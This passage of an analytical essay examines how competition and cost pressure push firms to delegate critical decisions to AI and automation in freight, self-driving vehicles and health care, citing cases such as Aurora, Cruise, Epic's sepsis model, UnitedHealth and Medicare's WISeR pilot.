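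Central banks have begun to study such agents in simulated markets. In June 2026, the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, announced a project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank in which language models act as portfolio managers (BIS's *Project Logos*, 2026). According to Breeden, the project aims to find out which design features lead agents to herd. A trading firm would struggle to answer that question alone, because it sees how its own agents respond to the market but not how its rivals' agents would respond to its own.

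## Freight and self-driving vehicles, where failures are visible

Freight companies usually have minutes or hours to make a decision, so a person could check most decisions. The pressure to delegate them to AI comes mainly from cost. American truckload carriers' operating losses averaged $2.30 per $100 of revenue in 2024, according to the American Transportation Research Institute, an industry research body. Large retailers also charge suppliers for late or incomplete deliveries. Walmart usually charges 3% of the cost of the goods, which would take 60% of the profit on a late shipment from a supplier with a 5% margin.

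Software was reordering stock, setting prices, planning routes and directing warehouse work long before AI agents existed. When it fails, customers notice missing goods, and when a driverless vehicle fails, bystanders may see it. Because these failures are easy to see, markets should punish unreliable automation here if they do so anywhere.

### FoxMeyer's hurried warehouse

FoxMeyer Drug, a Texas drug wholesaler, had sales of about $5 billion a year at its peak. In 1993, it began a $65 million project to move its business to SAP's R/3 software and automate a new warehouse at the same time. It expected to save $40 million to $50 million a year. That was only about 1% of sales, but drug wholesalers' margins were thin and shrinking. Insiders later said managers were so sure of the savings that they bid for contracts at prices that would be profitable only if the automation worked.

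FoxMeyer's major customer then went bankrupt. To replace the lost business, FoxMeyer signed a large hospital purchasing group and brought the launch forward by 90 days to serve it. The team tested only the parts of R/3 that it had set up, although an error in one part could cause errors in others. Many employees at the old warehouses, who expected to lose their jobs, left before the new warehouse was ready. The new system handled 10,000 transactions a day, compared with 420,000 on the old mainframes. In July 1996, FoxMeyer took a $34 million charge for mixed-up orders and inventory, and in August it filed for bankruptcy.

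People disagreed about how much of this was the automation's fault. FoxMeyer blamed its suppliers at the time, believing it could have kept operating if they had continued to sell to it on normal credit, according to The Tan Sheet's *FoxMeyer restrictive credit terms by suppliers drive wholesaler to Chapter 11*. In 1998, FoxMeyer's bankruptcy trustee sued Andersen Consulting, which had installed R/3, for $500 million. Tech Monitor reported his claim that a botched installation had played a key part in the collapse. He also sued SAP for the same amount, accusing it of fraud, negligence and breach of contract and alleging that its software had hastened the collapse, according to The Register's *SAP software "hastened" company's demise* (1998). An SAP executive replied that the case had no merit and that SAP had met all its obligations, the Dutch magazine Computable reported.

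All of them had money or a reputation at stake. Their accounts are partly compatible, since suppliers may have tightened credit because the failed automation was costing FoxMeyer so much. But a distributor that had lost its major customer and underpriced its contracts might have failed anyway. Scott (1999), in *The FoxMeyer Drugs' Bankruptcy*, analyzed the case as project risk and escalation, in which a company keeps spending money on a failing project.

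The silicone maker Dow Corning installed the same software in the same years, while facing stronger competition and $2 billion in lawsuits. When it was about to miss a deadline, it reduced the project's scope and kept the tests. It finished in 1998, on time and within budget. Competition alone therefore does not explain why FoxMeyer cut its testing, though FoxMeyer, unlike Dow Corning, lost a major customer halfway through. FoxMeyer had also promised customers the savings before achieving them, which made delay much more expensive.

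### What freight firms delegate to AI

Freight brokers match companies with goods to move with trucking firms, and the first broker to quote a price often gets the load. The American broker C.H. Robinson told investors in 2025 that its staff used to answer only about 60% to 65% of emailed requests for quotes, typically after 17 to 20 minutes. Its AI agents answered all of them in about half a minute, which puts pressure to automate on any competitor that still needs 20 minutes. C.H. Robinson also uses agents to enter orders and book appointments.

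A single wrong quote is rarely a critical error, though. If an agent underprices one load by $300, the broker loses $300. The danger is a fault that affects every quote. At 5,000 loads a day, a $100 error on each would cost $500,000 a day, so a broker needs an automatic limit on total losses more than it needs a person to approve each price.

Demand planning systems forecast sales and decide how much stock to order and where to put it. Amazon said in June 2025 that a new AI model had improved its regional forecasts for popular items by 20%. Errors in these systems can take months to appear. In 2001, Nike blamed new planning software for ordering too many of some shoes and too few of others, and estimated the lost sales at up to $100 million. Nike could afford this, but if a drug distributor made the same mistake, hospitals could run short of medicine. Firms that share a supplier can also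 fail together. A ransomware attack on the supply-chain software company Blue Yonder in November 2024 disrupted both Starbucks and British supermarkets.

### Driverless trucks

Steering a truck is a critical decision, and relying on human drivers limits how quickly freight can move. Fung (2026), in *The Most Polite Trucker in America Is a Driverless 18-Wheeler*, notes that drivers must stop to rest after 11 hours, while businesses complain of an acute driver shortage. The limit matters little on the 240 miles between Dallas and Houston, but Fort Worth to Phoenix is roughly 1,000 miles, or about 17 hours at 60 miles an hour. A lone driver has to add a ten-hour rest, so a driverless truck could make the trip in less than two thirds of the time.

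Aurora, a self-driving truck developer, began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in May 2025. Less than three weeks later, it moved an observer into the driver's seat at the request of Paccar, the trucks' manufacturer, according to Axios' *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again* (2025). Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, wrote that Paccar was concerned about prototype parts in the truck itself.

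Aurora insisted in *updating our driverless operations* that it did not need the observer, who would not operate the truck. It cited 2.7 million tests covering nearly 10,000 requirements, and more than 6,000 driverless miles. By the rule of three, 6,000 miles without a crash would show only that crashes happen less than once every 2,000 miles, so Aurora's argument depended almost entirely on the tests.

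Aurora's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) shows why the company wanted to run trucks without an observer. It had revenue of $1 million in the quarter and an operating loss of $244 million, and it expected more than half of the year's revenue to come in the last three months, after it launched those trucks. It had nearly $1.3 billion in cash and investments and planned to use about $200 million a quarter, which left money for roughly six more quarters, so it would have been in a hurry even without a rival.

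Paccar's request restrained Aurora only until Aurora had another manufacturer's truck to use. On July 22, 2026, Aurora launched its second generation of autonomous trucks, using vehicles from International, with no one required in the cab. Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026) reports that Aurora planned to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year and to start selling them to customers in 2027. Paccar is still a partner for factory-built trucks.

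Before the launch, Aurora completed a safety case for the new truck, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aurora wrote its own and decided when it was complete. It has also accepted substantial limits on its operations. Bad weather restricted its driverless runs in Texas about 40% of the time in 2025, Heavy Duty Trucking reported, before new software allowed driving in more rain, fog and wind. But Aurora approved driverless runs between Dallas and Laredo within six weeks of its first supervised trips there. That may be enough time if the route closely resembles roads its trucks already drive.

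By April 2026, Aurora's trucks had covered 370,000 driverless miles without a collision that the company attributed to its system. That record is consistent with a true rate as high as one such collision every 123,000 miles or so. The distance is also little more than a thousandth of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated self-driving vehicles would have to cover without a death to show that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

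Aurora's competitor Kodiak has also tied its launch to its safety case. In September 2026 it described the case as 93% complete and still planned to start driverless long-haul deliveries by the end of the year, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026). By December 1 the figure was 99%, and Kodiak said it would not start until the case was complete, according to a summary in AIAIAI.FYI's *Self-driving & robotaxis*. The percentage measures how much of the work Kodiak has finished, not how likely the truck is to be safe. A company that announces both a launch date and a safety condition will be tempted to relax the condition if the safety work runs late.

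### Uber and Cruise before their crashes

Developers of driverless taxis have dealt with this for longer. Uber and Cruise each had a serious crash and later stopped building driverless taxis, while Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, kept growing. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this history in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay as evidence that safety is good for business.

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. But the software kept changing how it classified her, and Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It did not detect the emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to then delay hard braking for one second,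 to avoid braking violently at false alarms. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-installed Volvo emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, so that the two would not interfere with each other.

That left the operator, who was looking at her phone. About five months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the immediate cause and found that Uber's poor risk assessment, supervision and safety culture had contributed. It did not name competition as a cause. The NTSB documented how Uber cut its safety margins, but its investigation cannot show whether Uber would have kept them if Waymo had not been ahead.

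Cruise, owned mostly by General Motors, was carrying passengers in driverless cars in San Francisco when one of its cars injured a woman on October 2, 2023. A human driver hit her first and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that employees showed officials video of the crash and let it "speak for itself", although connection problems kept some officials from seeing all of it.

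Cruise's first written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) left out the dragging. On October 24, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise later admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report.

### Who imposed the costs

Customers did little to punish these failures. Cruise's passengers had only three weeks to react before the state stopped the service. Passengers did not abandon Waymo after it recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, a record for the state (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). In freight, the trucking company Hirschbach signed a preliminary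 agreement for 500 Aurora trucks while Aurora still had to carry the observer. Hirschbach could see that Aurora's deliveries arrived on time, but it could learn little about rare crashes from 370,000 miles of driving.

Partners and investors reacted inconsistently. Paccar acted before any serious accident, whereas Toyota and two other investors put $1 billion into Uber's self-driving unit about a year after Herzberg's death. Uber sold the unit to Aurora in 2020, when the pandemic had badly hurt its main business. GM stopped funding Cruise's taxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. It cited increasing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The crash had set Cruise back by more than a year, so GM's decision was partly a delayed effect of the crash and partly a judgment that Waymo was too far ahead.

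Regulators acted fastest. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the death, and California suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after Cruise's crash. Cruise paid about $2.1 million in state and federal penalties, a tiny fraction of what GM had invested. Losing the permits cost far more because Cruise could no longer operate in its main market.

Requiring a permit is a good check on competitive pressure because a firm cannot gain customers by launching without one. But this check depends on the regulator knowing enough to refuse or withdraw the permit, and much of that information comes from the company. Arizona supervised Uber's tests so little that the NTSB criticized the state as well. Texas required no permit for driverless trucks when Aurora launched. A 2025 law now requires companies to get the state's authorization, though they do so largely by certifying that they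 meet its conditions.

California allowed no heavy driverless trucks on its roads until 2026. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reports that the state issued the first test permits to Aurora and Kodiak in August, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the new rules repealed. A long ban keeps firms from racing each other to deploy driverless trucks, but it also delays any reduction in deaths that safer trucks would bring.

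### Crash rates and what they divide by

The companies' published records are hard to compare because they cover different kinds of events and very different distances. Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in each car to monitor the system.

| Company | Distance and period | Events counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 127 million driverless miles, to September 2025 | Crashes with any injury | About 80% fewer than human drivers |
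| Waymo | The same | Crashes with a serious injury or death | About 90% fewer than human drivers |
| Cruise | First million driverless miles, to early 2023 | All collisions | 54% fewer than human drivers |
| Tesla | Roughly 800,000 miles in Austin, to January 2026 | Crashes reported to NHTSA, including minor ones | 14, or one per 57,000 miles |
| Aurora | 370,000 driverless truck miles, to April 2026 | Collisions that Aurora attributes to its system | None |

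All the figures except Tesla's come from the companies' own analyses. Aurora has driven the least and decides which collisions to count, so its figure doesn't show that it is the safest. Tesla's figure looks poor, but it includes scrapes that human drivers would never report. The monitors may also have prevented other crashes, in which case the software alone would have done worse.

Waymo has by far the strongest evidence, but Hubbard reports that nearly half of the miles it now drives in California carry no passenger. This weakens its comparison with human drivers, because an empty car has nobody inside to injure, while a human-driven car always has at least a driver. The empty trips also add traffic. If Waymo has 80% fewer injury crashes per mile but drives two miles for every mile with a passenger, it has about 60% fewer per passenger mile than people driving themselves. Waymo would compare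 better with ordinary taxis, which also drive empty between customers.

Cruise's crash figures looked good a few months before California stopped its driverless operations. But a low average crash rate could not show how the car would behave with a person trapped underneath, or how the company would report such an incident.

### What four firms can show

Of Uber, Cruise, Waymo and Tesla, only Waymo and Tesla still develop and run their own driverless taxis. If caution had no effect on which two survived, the most cautious of the four would still have had a 50% chance of being one of them. People may call Waymo cautious partly because it succeeded. It started before the others, as a Google project in 2009, and its owner could afford years of losses. A smaller company that was equally careful might have run out of money.

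*The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) describes the autonomous trucking industry of the early 2020s as a graveyard of failed startups and research projects. Waymo set aside its truck program in 2023 to concentrate on taxis. Being careful evidently did not guarantee success in trucking, but a full test would need to compare the safety of the companies that closed with that of the companies that survived.

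Events in 2026 have strengthened the case that a safe firm can win. Besides providing a record number of rides, Waymo was discussing an employee share sale that would value it at about $140 billion, according to a Bloomberg report summarized by AIAIAI.FYI. Not all of its competitors have rushed. Uber, which now offers other companies' driverless taxis through its app, postponed the public launch of one San Francisco Bay Area service from 2026 to early 2027, according to AiSeek's *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests in Four Bay Area Cities* (2026).

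The claim that less careful firms lose has gained much less support. Tesla has expanded even though its public record on safety is far thinner than Waymo's. Elon Musk told shareholders in December that its Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, get stuck and that staff then drive them remotely. He also said that a Miami service would start soon. Tesla's case shows that a firm can keep growing while its failures are public, but not that Tesla is unsafe, because a stuck car is more often an inconvenience than a danger.

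Waymo's success may also put pressure on other firms. In the same week, Uber and its partner Motional removed the safety drivers from their taxis in Las Vegas, a step Bloomberg described as helping them catch up with Waymo. They may have had ample evidence that the cars were ready. Austin may eventually provide a better test of how customers respond to a serious crash, because both Waymo and Tesla carry passengers there and riders could switch from one to the other before any regulator acted.

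## Health care, where failures are hard to see

When a driverless taxi hits someone, investigators can usually find out whether the car was at fault. But patients often cannot tell whether software played any part when an infection goes unnoticed for several hours or an insurer wrongly refuses to pay for a nursing home. Errors also affect hospitals and insurers differently. A hospital that misses an infection ends up with a sicker patient and perhaps a lawsuit, while an insurer that wrongly refuses a treatment saves the cost unless someone objects.

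### The sepsis alarm

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill. Prompt treatment saves lives, but doctors often struggle to recognize it early. In 2018, Epic, a medical records software company, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model before outside researchers had tested it adequately.

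*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model's scores against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays. The model missed 1,709 of those cases (67%) and caught 843. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%), so only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Doctors had already given most of the 843 patients antibiotics in time. An alert could have helped the other 183, about one for every 38 patients flagged.

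Epic's own tests gave the model a score of 0.76 to 0.83, but it scored 0.63 in Michigan. The score is the chance that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher risk rating than a random patient without it, so random guessing would score 0.5. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives one reason for the gap. Epic had counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, so the model could score well by detecting what doctors already knew. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that tests at other hospitals produced scores from 0.47 to 0.83, so no hospital could safely rely on another's result.

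Staff still judged each patient, so hospitals did not delegate treatment to this model. But hospitals relied on it before anyone had established that it was reliable, and when the model misses a patient, no alert prompts staff to take a second look.

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions at four health systems. With the alarm set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. The new version scored 0.82 to 0.92 on the standard measure, broadly consistent with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic reported from its own tests. Staff would still have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one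 patient who would develop sepsis within the next 12 hours. The study did not test whether the alerts saved lives.

The risk score at which the alarm caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100 across health systems. A hospital that copied another's setting might therefore give its nurses too many alerts or miss most of its cases.

By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, although nobody had yet published a test of it across several health systems. More than 100 health care organizations were still using the old one, four years after the Michigan study. Inertia is a more likely reason for that than competition, since a hospital trying to outdo its rivals would have wanted the better version.

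### How many hospitals check their models

In 2024, 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI connected to their patient records, up from 66% the year before, according to the federal health technology office ASTP (2025). Most had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy and bias, but fewer had evaluated all or most of them.

An earlier study by Paige Nong and colleagues, published in Health Affairs in 2025, found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked for bias, according to Healthcare Dive. About a quarter of all hospitals (0.65 × 0.39) therefore used predictive models without reporting that they had checked accuracy on their own patients. Some of those models only schedule appointments, so the figure does not measure how many hospitals took a serious risk.

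Hospitals with high profit margins and those in larger systems were more likely to test their predictive AI models. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* adds that hospitals tested models they had built themselves more often than hospitals tested models from the supplier of their electronic health records. A supplier's model is convenient because it comes with software the hospital already has, but a hospital without data scientists may have no way to test it.

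There seems to be no good study of whether local competition makes hospitals adopt such models sooner or test them less. ASTP found that small, rural and independent hospitals lagged in adoption. Rural hospitals usually have fewer rivals, which fits the idea that competition speeds up adoption, but they also have less money and fewer technical staff. A good study would compare hospitals of similar size and wealth that use the same records software but face different numbers of rivals.

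Hospitals had reasons besides competition to install a sepsis alarm. Federal health agencies judge them on their sepsis rates, so even a hospital with no rival nearby would want to detect cases sooner. Patients are unlikely to know which alarm a hospital uses or how often it misses a case. In the 1990s, English hospitals cut waiting times, which buyers could see, while death rates rose. A hospital could similarly win patients with quick appointments while neglecting its alarm. ASTP found that hospitals' use of predictive AI was growing fastest in billing and scheduling, where errors are less likely to injure anyone.

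### How an insurer can gain from its errors

Health insurers often require prior authorization, which means they will pay for certain treatments only if the doctor gets approval first. Automating these reviews saves the insurer money on staff time, and it saves much more if the system also refuses more requests. Some refusals prevent useless or harmful treatment. But when a refusal is wrong, the insurer still saves money while the patient goes without care or pays for it themselves.

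Appeals are supposed to correct wrongful refusals of care, but most refusals are never appealed. In Medicare Advantage, the government pays private insurers a fixed monthly amount to cover each older or disabled member. The health research group KFF found that these insurers refused 6.4% of prior authorization requests in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the refusals that were appealed. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses 100 nursing home stays that would have cost $10,000 each. At those rates, it would end up paying for about ten (100 × 0.117 × 0.817) and save roughly $900,000 on the rest.

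In the earlier example of an externality, a firm paid for a tenth of the harm its errors caused. Here the insurer makes money from the error. That gain is limited, because a patient who leaves care too soon may return to the hospital at the insurer's expense, and members may sue or complain to regulators. But an insurer still has much less reason than a hospital to look for this kind of error.

People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, and some win because their doctor sends in a missing document, so the high reversal rate does not show that most refusals are wrong. The share of all refusals that were wrong would be about 10% if every unappealed refusal was correct, and about 82% if unappealed refusals were wrong as often as appealed ones. Researchers could narrow this range by having independent doctors review a random sample of all refusals, appealed or not.

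### Denials at UnitedHealth and Cigna

In October 2024, the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported on the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers, UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. The report examined their coverage of care after a hospital stay, such as rehabilitation or time in a nursing home. Between 2020 and 2022, while UnitedHealthcare was automating more of its reviews, the share of requests for this care that it refused rose from 10.9% to 22.7%. UnitedHealth replied that the report mischaracterized its practices and ignored Medicare's own demands for closer scrutiny of this care.

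The timing alone does not show that automation caused the rise. Insurers relaxed many reviews early in the pandemic, so 2020 may be an unusually low starting point. But the subcommittee also found that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for skilled nursing homes was nine times as high in 2022 as in 2019, before the pandemic.

In 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it used a program called nH Predict to override doctors and cut off care. The program estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving the hospital. UnitedHealth's Optum division said that the program guides care planning and does not make coverage decisions, as Becker's reported in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

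The families also alleged that the program had a 90% error rate, because patients won nine in ten appeals. By their own account, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Successful appeals would then amount to about 0.18% of refusals, which is very weak evidence about the 99.8% that were never appealed.

The court has not yet decided whether UnitedHealth did anything wrong. In 2025, a judge dismissed several claims but let the families argue that the company had broken its contracts with members. Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that in March 2026 another judge ordered the company to hand over at least some of the documents in six of the seven categories the families had requested. The families also want to represent other members, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*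 (2026) gave them until September 14 to submit expert evidence on that question. The *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows that the two sides were still arguing in August about whether UnitedHealth could add a new defense.

Cigna used simpler software. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program flagged tests that Cigna didn't consider appropriate for the patient's diagnosis, and doctors signed off on the refusals in batches. Cigna said that the program was not AI, that it covered low-cost tests and that patients had already received their care. Such refusals are less dangerous than ending a nursing home stay, though some patients could still get a bill. But nobody can judge a claim in 1.2 seconds, so Cigna had in effect delegated these decisions to the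 program.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, rarely required prior authorization until January 2026, when the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began testing it in six states under a program called WISeR. The pilot covers services that CMS considers prone to fraud or waste, such as steroid injections for back pain. CMS hired one technology company for each state and encouraged the companies to use AI. Doctors can treat patients without requesting authorization, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays, as GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) explains.

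CMS pays the companies a share of the spending they avert, but pays its ordinary claims contractors for the cost of their reviews. As safeguards, it requires a human clinician to review every denial and takes away a company's payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal (Hanson, 2026, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*).

Companies that score poorly on quality also earn less, but EFF, a digital rights group that sued for the program's records, found that low scores reduce payments by only 5% to 10%. If pay rose in proportion to denials, a company that denied 25% of requests instead of 20% would earn 25% more. After a 10% penalty, it would still earn 12.5% more (1.25 × 0.9 = 1.125). The gain would be smaller if patients appealed and won.

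The program began with delays. Hanson describes letters in which CMS told the New Jersey company that 459 cases were awaiting decision letters, some for as long as 23 days, although it was supposed to decide within three. The Ohio company's website for requests still wasn't working more than a month after it was due to open. A survey of 16 hospitals in Washington State found that approval alone took four to eight weeks for procedures that hospitals used to complete in about two. Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, writes that the records EFF obtained also include reports of harm to patients. However, the CMS letters do not show that anyone lost necessary care, and delays are a different problem from wrong decisions.

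Patients in the six states received 15% fewer steroid injections in the first half of the year than trends elsewhere would predict, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). Use of the other targeted services studied fell by nearly 20%. The differences shrank after the first three months, perhaps because doctors learned how to get approval. The researchers could not tell whether the treatment patients missed was wasteful or necessary.

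Early figures from Texas suggest that human review made a difference. The company there initially approved about 62% of requests, and approvals rose to 84% after physicians reviewed the rest, according to the Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026). For every 100 requests, physicians approved about 22 of the 38 that were not approved at first. Those 22 were not necessarily software errors, since the software may approve only easy cases and refer doubtful ones to physicians. But if the company had denied every request it did not initially approve, it would have issued more than twice as many denials.

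It is also unclear how much the AI decides. An engineer told Think Global Health that CMS employees were making the final decisions and that the technology played little or no role. If that is true throughout the program, its problems are mostly due to prior authorization and rushed software, and Medicare has delegated less to AI than critics fear.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs and excludes controlled substances. Utah agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic if the company followed its contract with the state, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

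The pilot is designed to reduce human review in stages. According to Healthesystems, physicians approve each renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy, then review renewals for the next 1,000 patients after they are sent. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases, which would be a much weaker safeguard. The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, so Doctronic had not yet taken over the decision.

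Over the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. Doctronic also reports that either the first or a second physician agreed with 97% of these recommendations. This figure favors the system because the second physician reviewed only cases where the first had asked for more information, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. Full automation would have renewed the remaining 3%, or about two in every 100 requests (0.72 × 0.03), without either physician's agreement.

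When the system declined to renew a prescription, physicians thought it was being too cautious in 31% of cases. Doctronic's co-chief executive said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. This would help patients who need their medicine, but the earlier safety record would not fully apply to the changed system. Even without that change, the record will be short. If all 1,250 patients in the first two phases avoided serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about one in 400, by the rule of three.

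The physicians who supplied these figures work for Doctronic, though Utah has since begun an independent evaluation. In the pilot's first three months, neither the company nor the public reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot helped patients.

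The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started. In April, the board asked the state to suspend it. The board argued that each renewal is a chance to catch side effects and drug interactions, and that "AI or other financial motivations" had overridden patient safety. The medical argument could be right even though doctors also have a financial interest in keeping this work. The state continued the pilot and formed a working group with the board.

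Doctronic had no rival to keep up with in the pilot, but it did have a choice of states. Its founders told Fierce Healthcare that they chose Utah partly because it had the "most mature AI sandbox", a program that relaxes rules for companies testing AI. They had also talked to regulators in Arizona. States that want to attract such companies may feel pressure to relax their rules, even if the companies are not competing with each other. Utah had about 40 proposals for new pilots to evaluate by the time it prepared its slides for the board, *Healthcare AI*.

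### Rules that require a human reviewer

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting AI refuse, delay or change care on the grounds that it is medically unnecessary. A licensed physician or other qualified professional must decide, considering the patient's own records and the treating doctor's recommendation. Medicare Advantage has similar rules. CMS told insurers in 2024 that they could use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient would need care, but could not end care based on the prediction alone.

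These rules establish who makes the decision, but they don't guarantee that the person has enough time. California already required a qualified professional to make such refusals before SB 1120, and Cigna's doctors did sign theirs. The new law sets no minimum time for a review. Real review is expensive, as a calculation for Cigna's 300,000 refusals shows, assuming that a doctor's time costs $150 an hour:

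| Time per claim | Total doctors' time | Cost per claim | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 100 hours | $0.05 | $15,000 |
| 1 minute | 5,000 hours | $2.50 | $750,000 |
| 10 minutes | 50,000 hours | $25 | $7.5 million |

If regulators could make insurers have a doctor spend ten minutes on each refusal, at a cost of $25, refusing a $20 test would no longer save money, and insurers would probably pay for it. The rule would then protect patients mainly by making small refusals unprofitable. It would do much less for patients who need a nursing home stay, where the possible saving is far more than $25.

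Reviewers also need the authority to overrule the software. The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that UnitedHealth's subsidiary had set its staff a target of keeping nursing home stays within 1% of the length that nH Predict projected. Employees with such a target can overrule the program, but they risk their performance ratings if they do it often. A regulator could measure how often reviewers disagree with the software. If they almost never do, outside doctors could check a sample of cases to determine whether the software is extremely good or the review is a formality.

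SB 1120 also does not apply to Medicare or to plans in which employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves, because federal law governs both. It requires human judgment only when an insurer wants to refuse or change care. This makes sense for insurance, where a wrong approval mostly costs money, but a similar rule would be little help in Utah, where the main danger is that the system renews a drug it should have stopped.

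### Competition or ordinary cost-cutting

Most of the pressure on insurers would exist without competition. An insurer with no rivals would still save money by replacing reviewers with software, and would still keep the savings from wrongful refusals. WISeR comes close to showing this in practice, because each company has a state to itself and cannot lose patients to a faster competitor, yet earns more when Medicare pays for less care. WISeR's start was rushed because of a date the government had set. CMS was free to slow down, and in April it delayed prior authorization for two of the planned services to allow more time to prepare.

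Competition may have influenced WISeR indirectly. The companies competed for their contracts, and when CMS invited applications, it noted that Medicare Advantage insurers already used AI for such reviews. CMS seems to have been following the insurers' example more than fearing that it would lose business to them.

Competition could still make matters worse in Medicare Advantage, where insurers compete for members through low premiums and extra benefits such as dental care. Suppose automated refusals save $10 per member per month. A monopolist would keep the money, but a competing insurer might spend it on dental care, and a rival that kept its human reviewers would then have a less attractive plan. Members see the dental benefit when they choose a plan, but do not discover the refusals until they are ill. Nobody seems to have measured the size of this effect. Researchers could check whether,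 after insurers automated their reviews, refusals rose more in counties with many competing plans than in counties with few.

Figures from another market suggest that competition leaves insurers considerable freedom in how many claims they deny. Insurers selling individual plans on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace, denied 19% of claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks in 2024, but rates ranged from 3% to 36% across insurers, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024*. If competition forced every insurer to deny as much as its harshest rival, the range should be narrower. The comparison is rough, because the insurers operate in different states and many denials concern paperwork or services the plan never covered.

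Since March 2026, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to publish how often they refuse prior authorization and how often appeals succeed. This gives careful insurers a way to compete on something other than price. But the published rates combine many kinds of treatment, and a healthy person choosing a plan does not know which treatment she will need.

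## How safety margins shrink and whether firms can restore them

A firm can keep human review as a formal step while cutting the time spent on it, as Cigna did when its doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each refusal they signed. A safety margin can shrink this way without anyone deciding to abolish it, because managers and staff make a series of small savings that each seem harmless.

### Drift toward the boundary

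In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described work as taking place within three boundaries. Beyond the first, the firm loses too much money to survive; beyond the second, staff have more work than they can bear; and beyond the third, the work is no longer safe. Managers cut costs to stay away from the first boundary, and staff look for easier methods to stay away from the second. Both pressures move the work toward the safety boundary. People also vary how they do their jobs from day to day, so they keep finding new ways to save money or effort.

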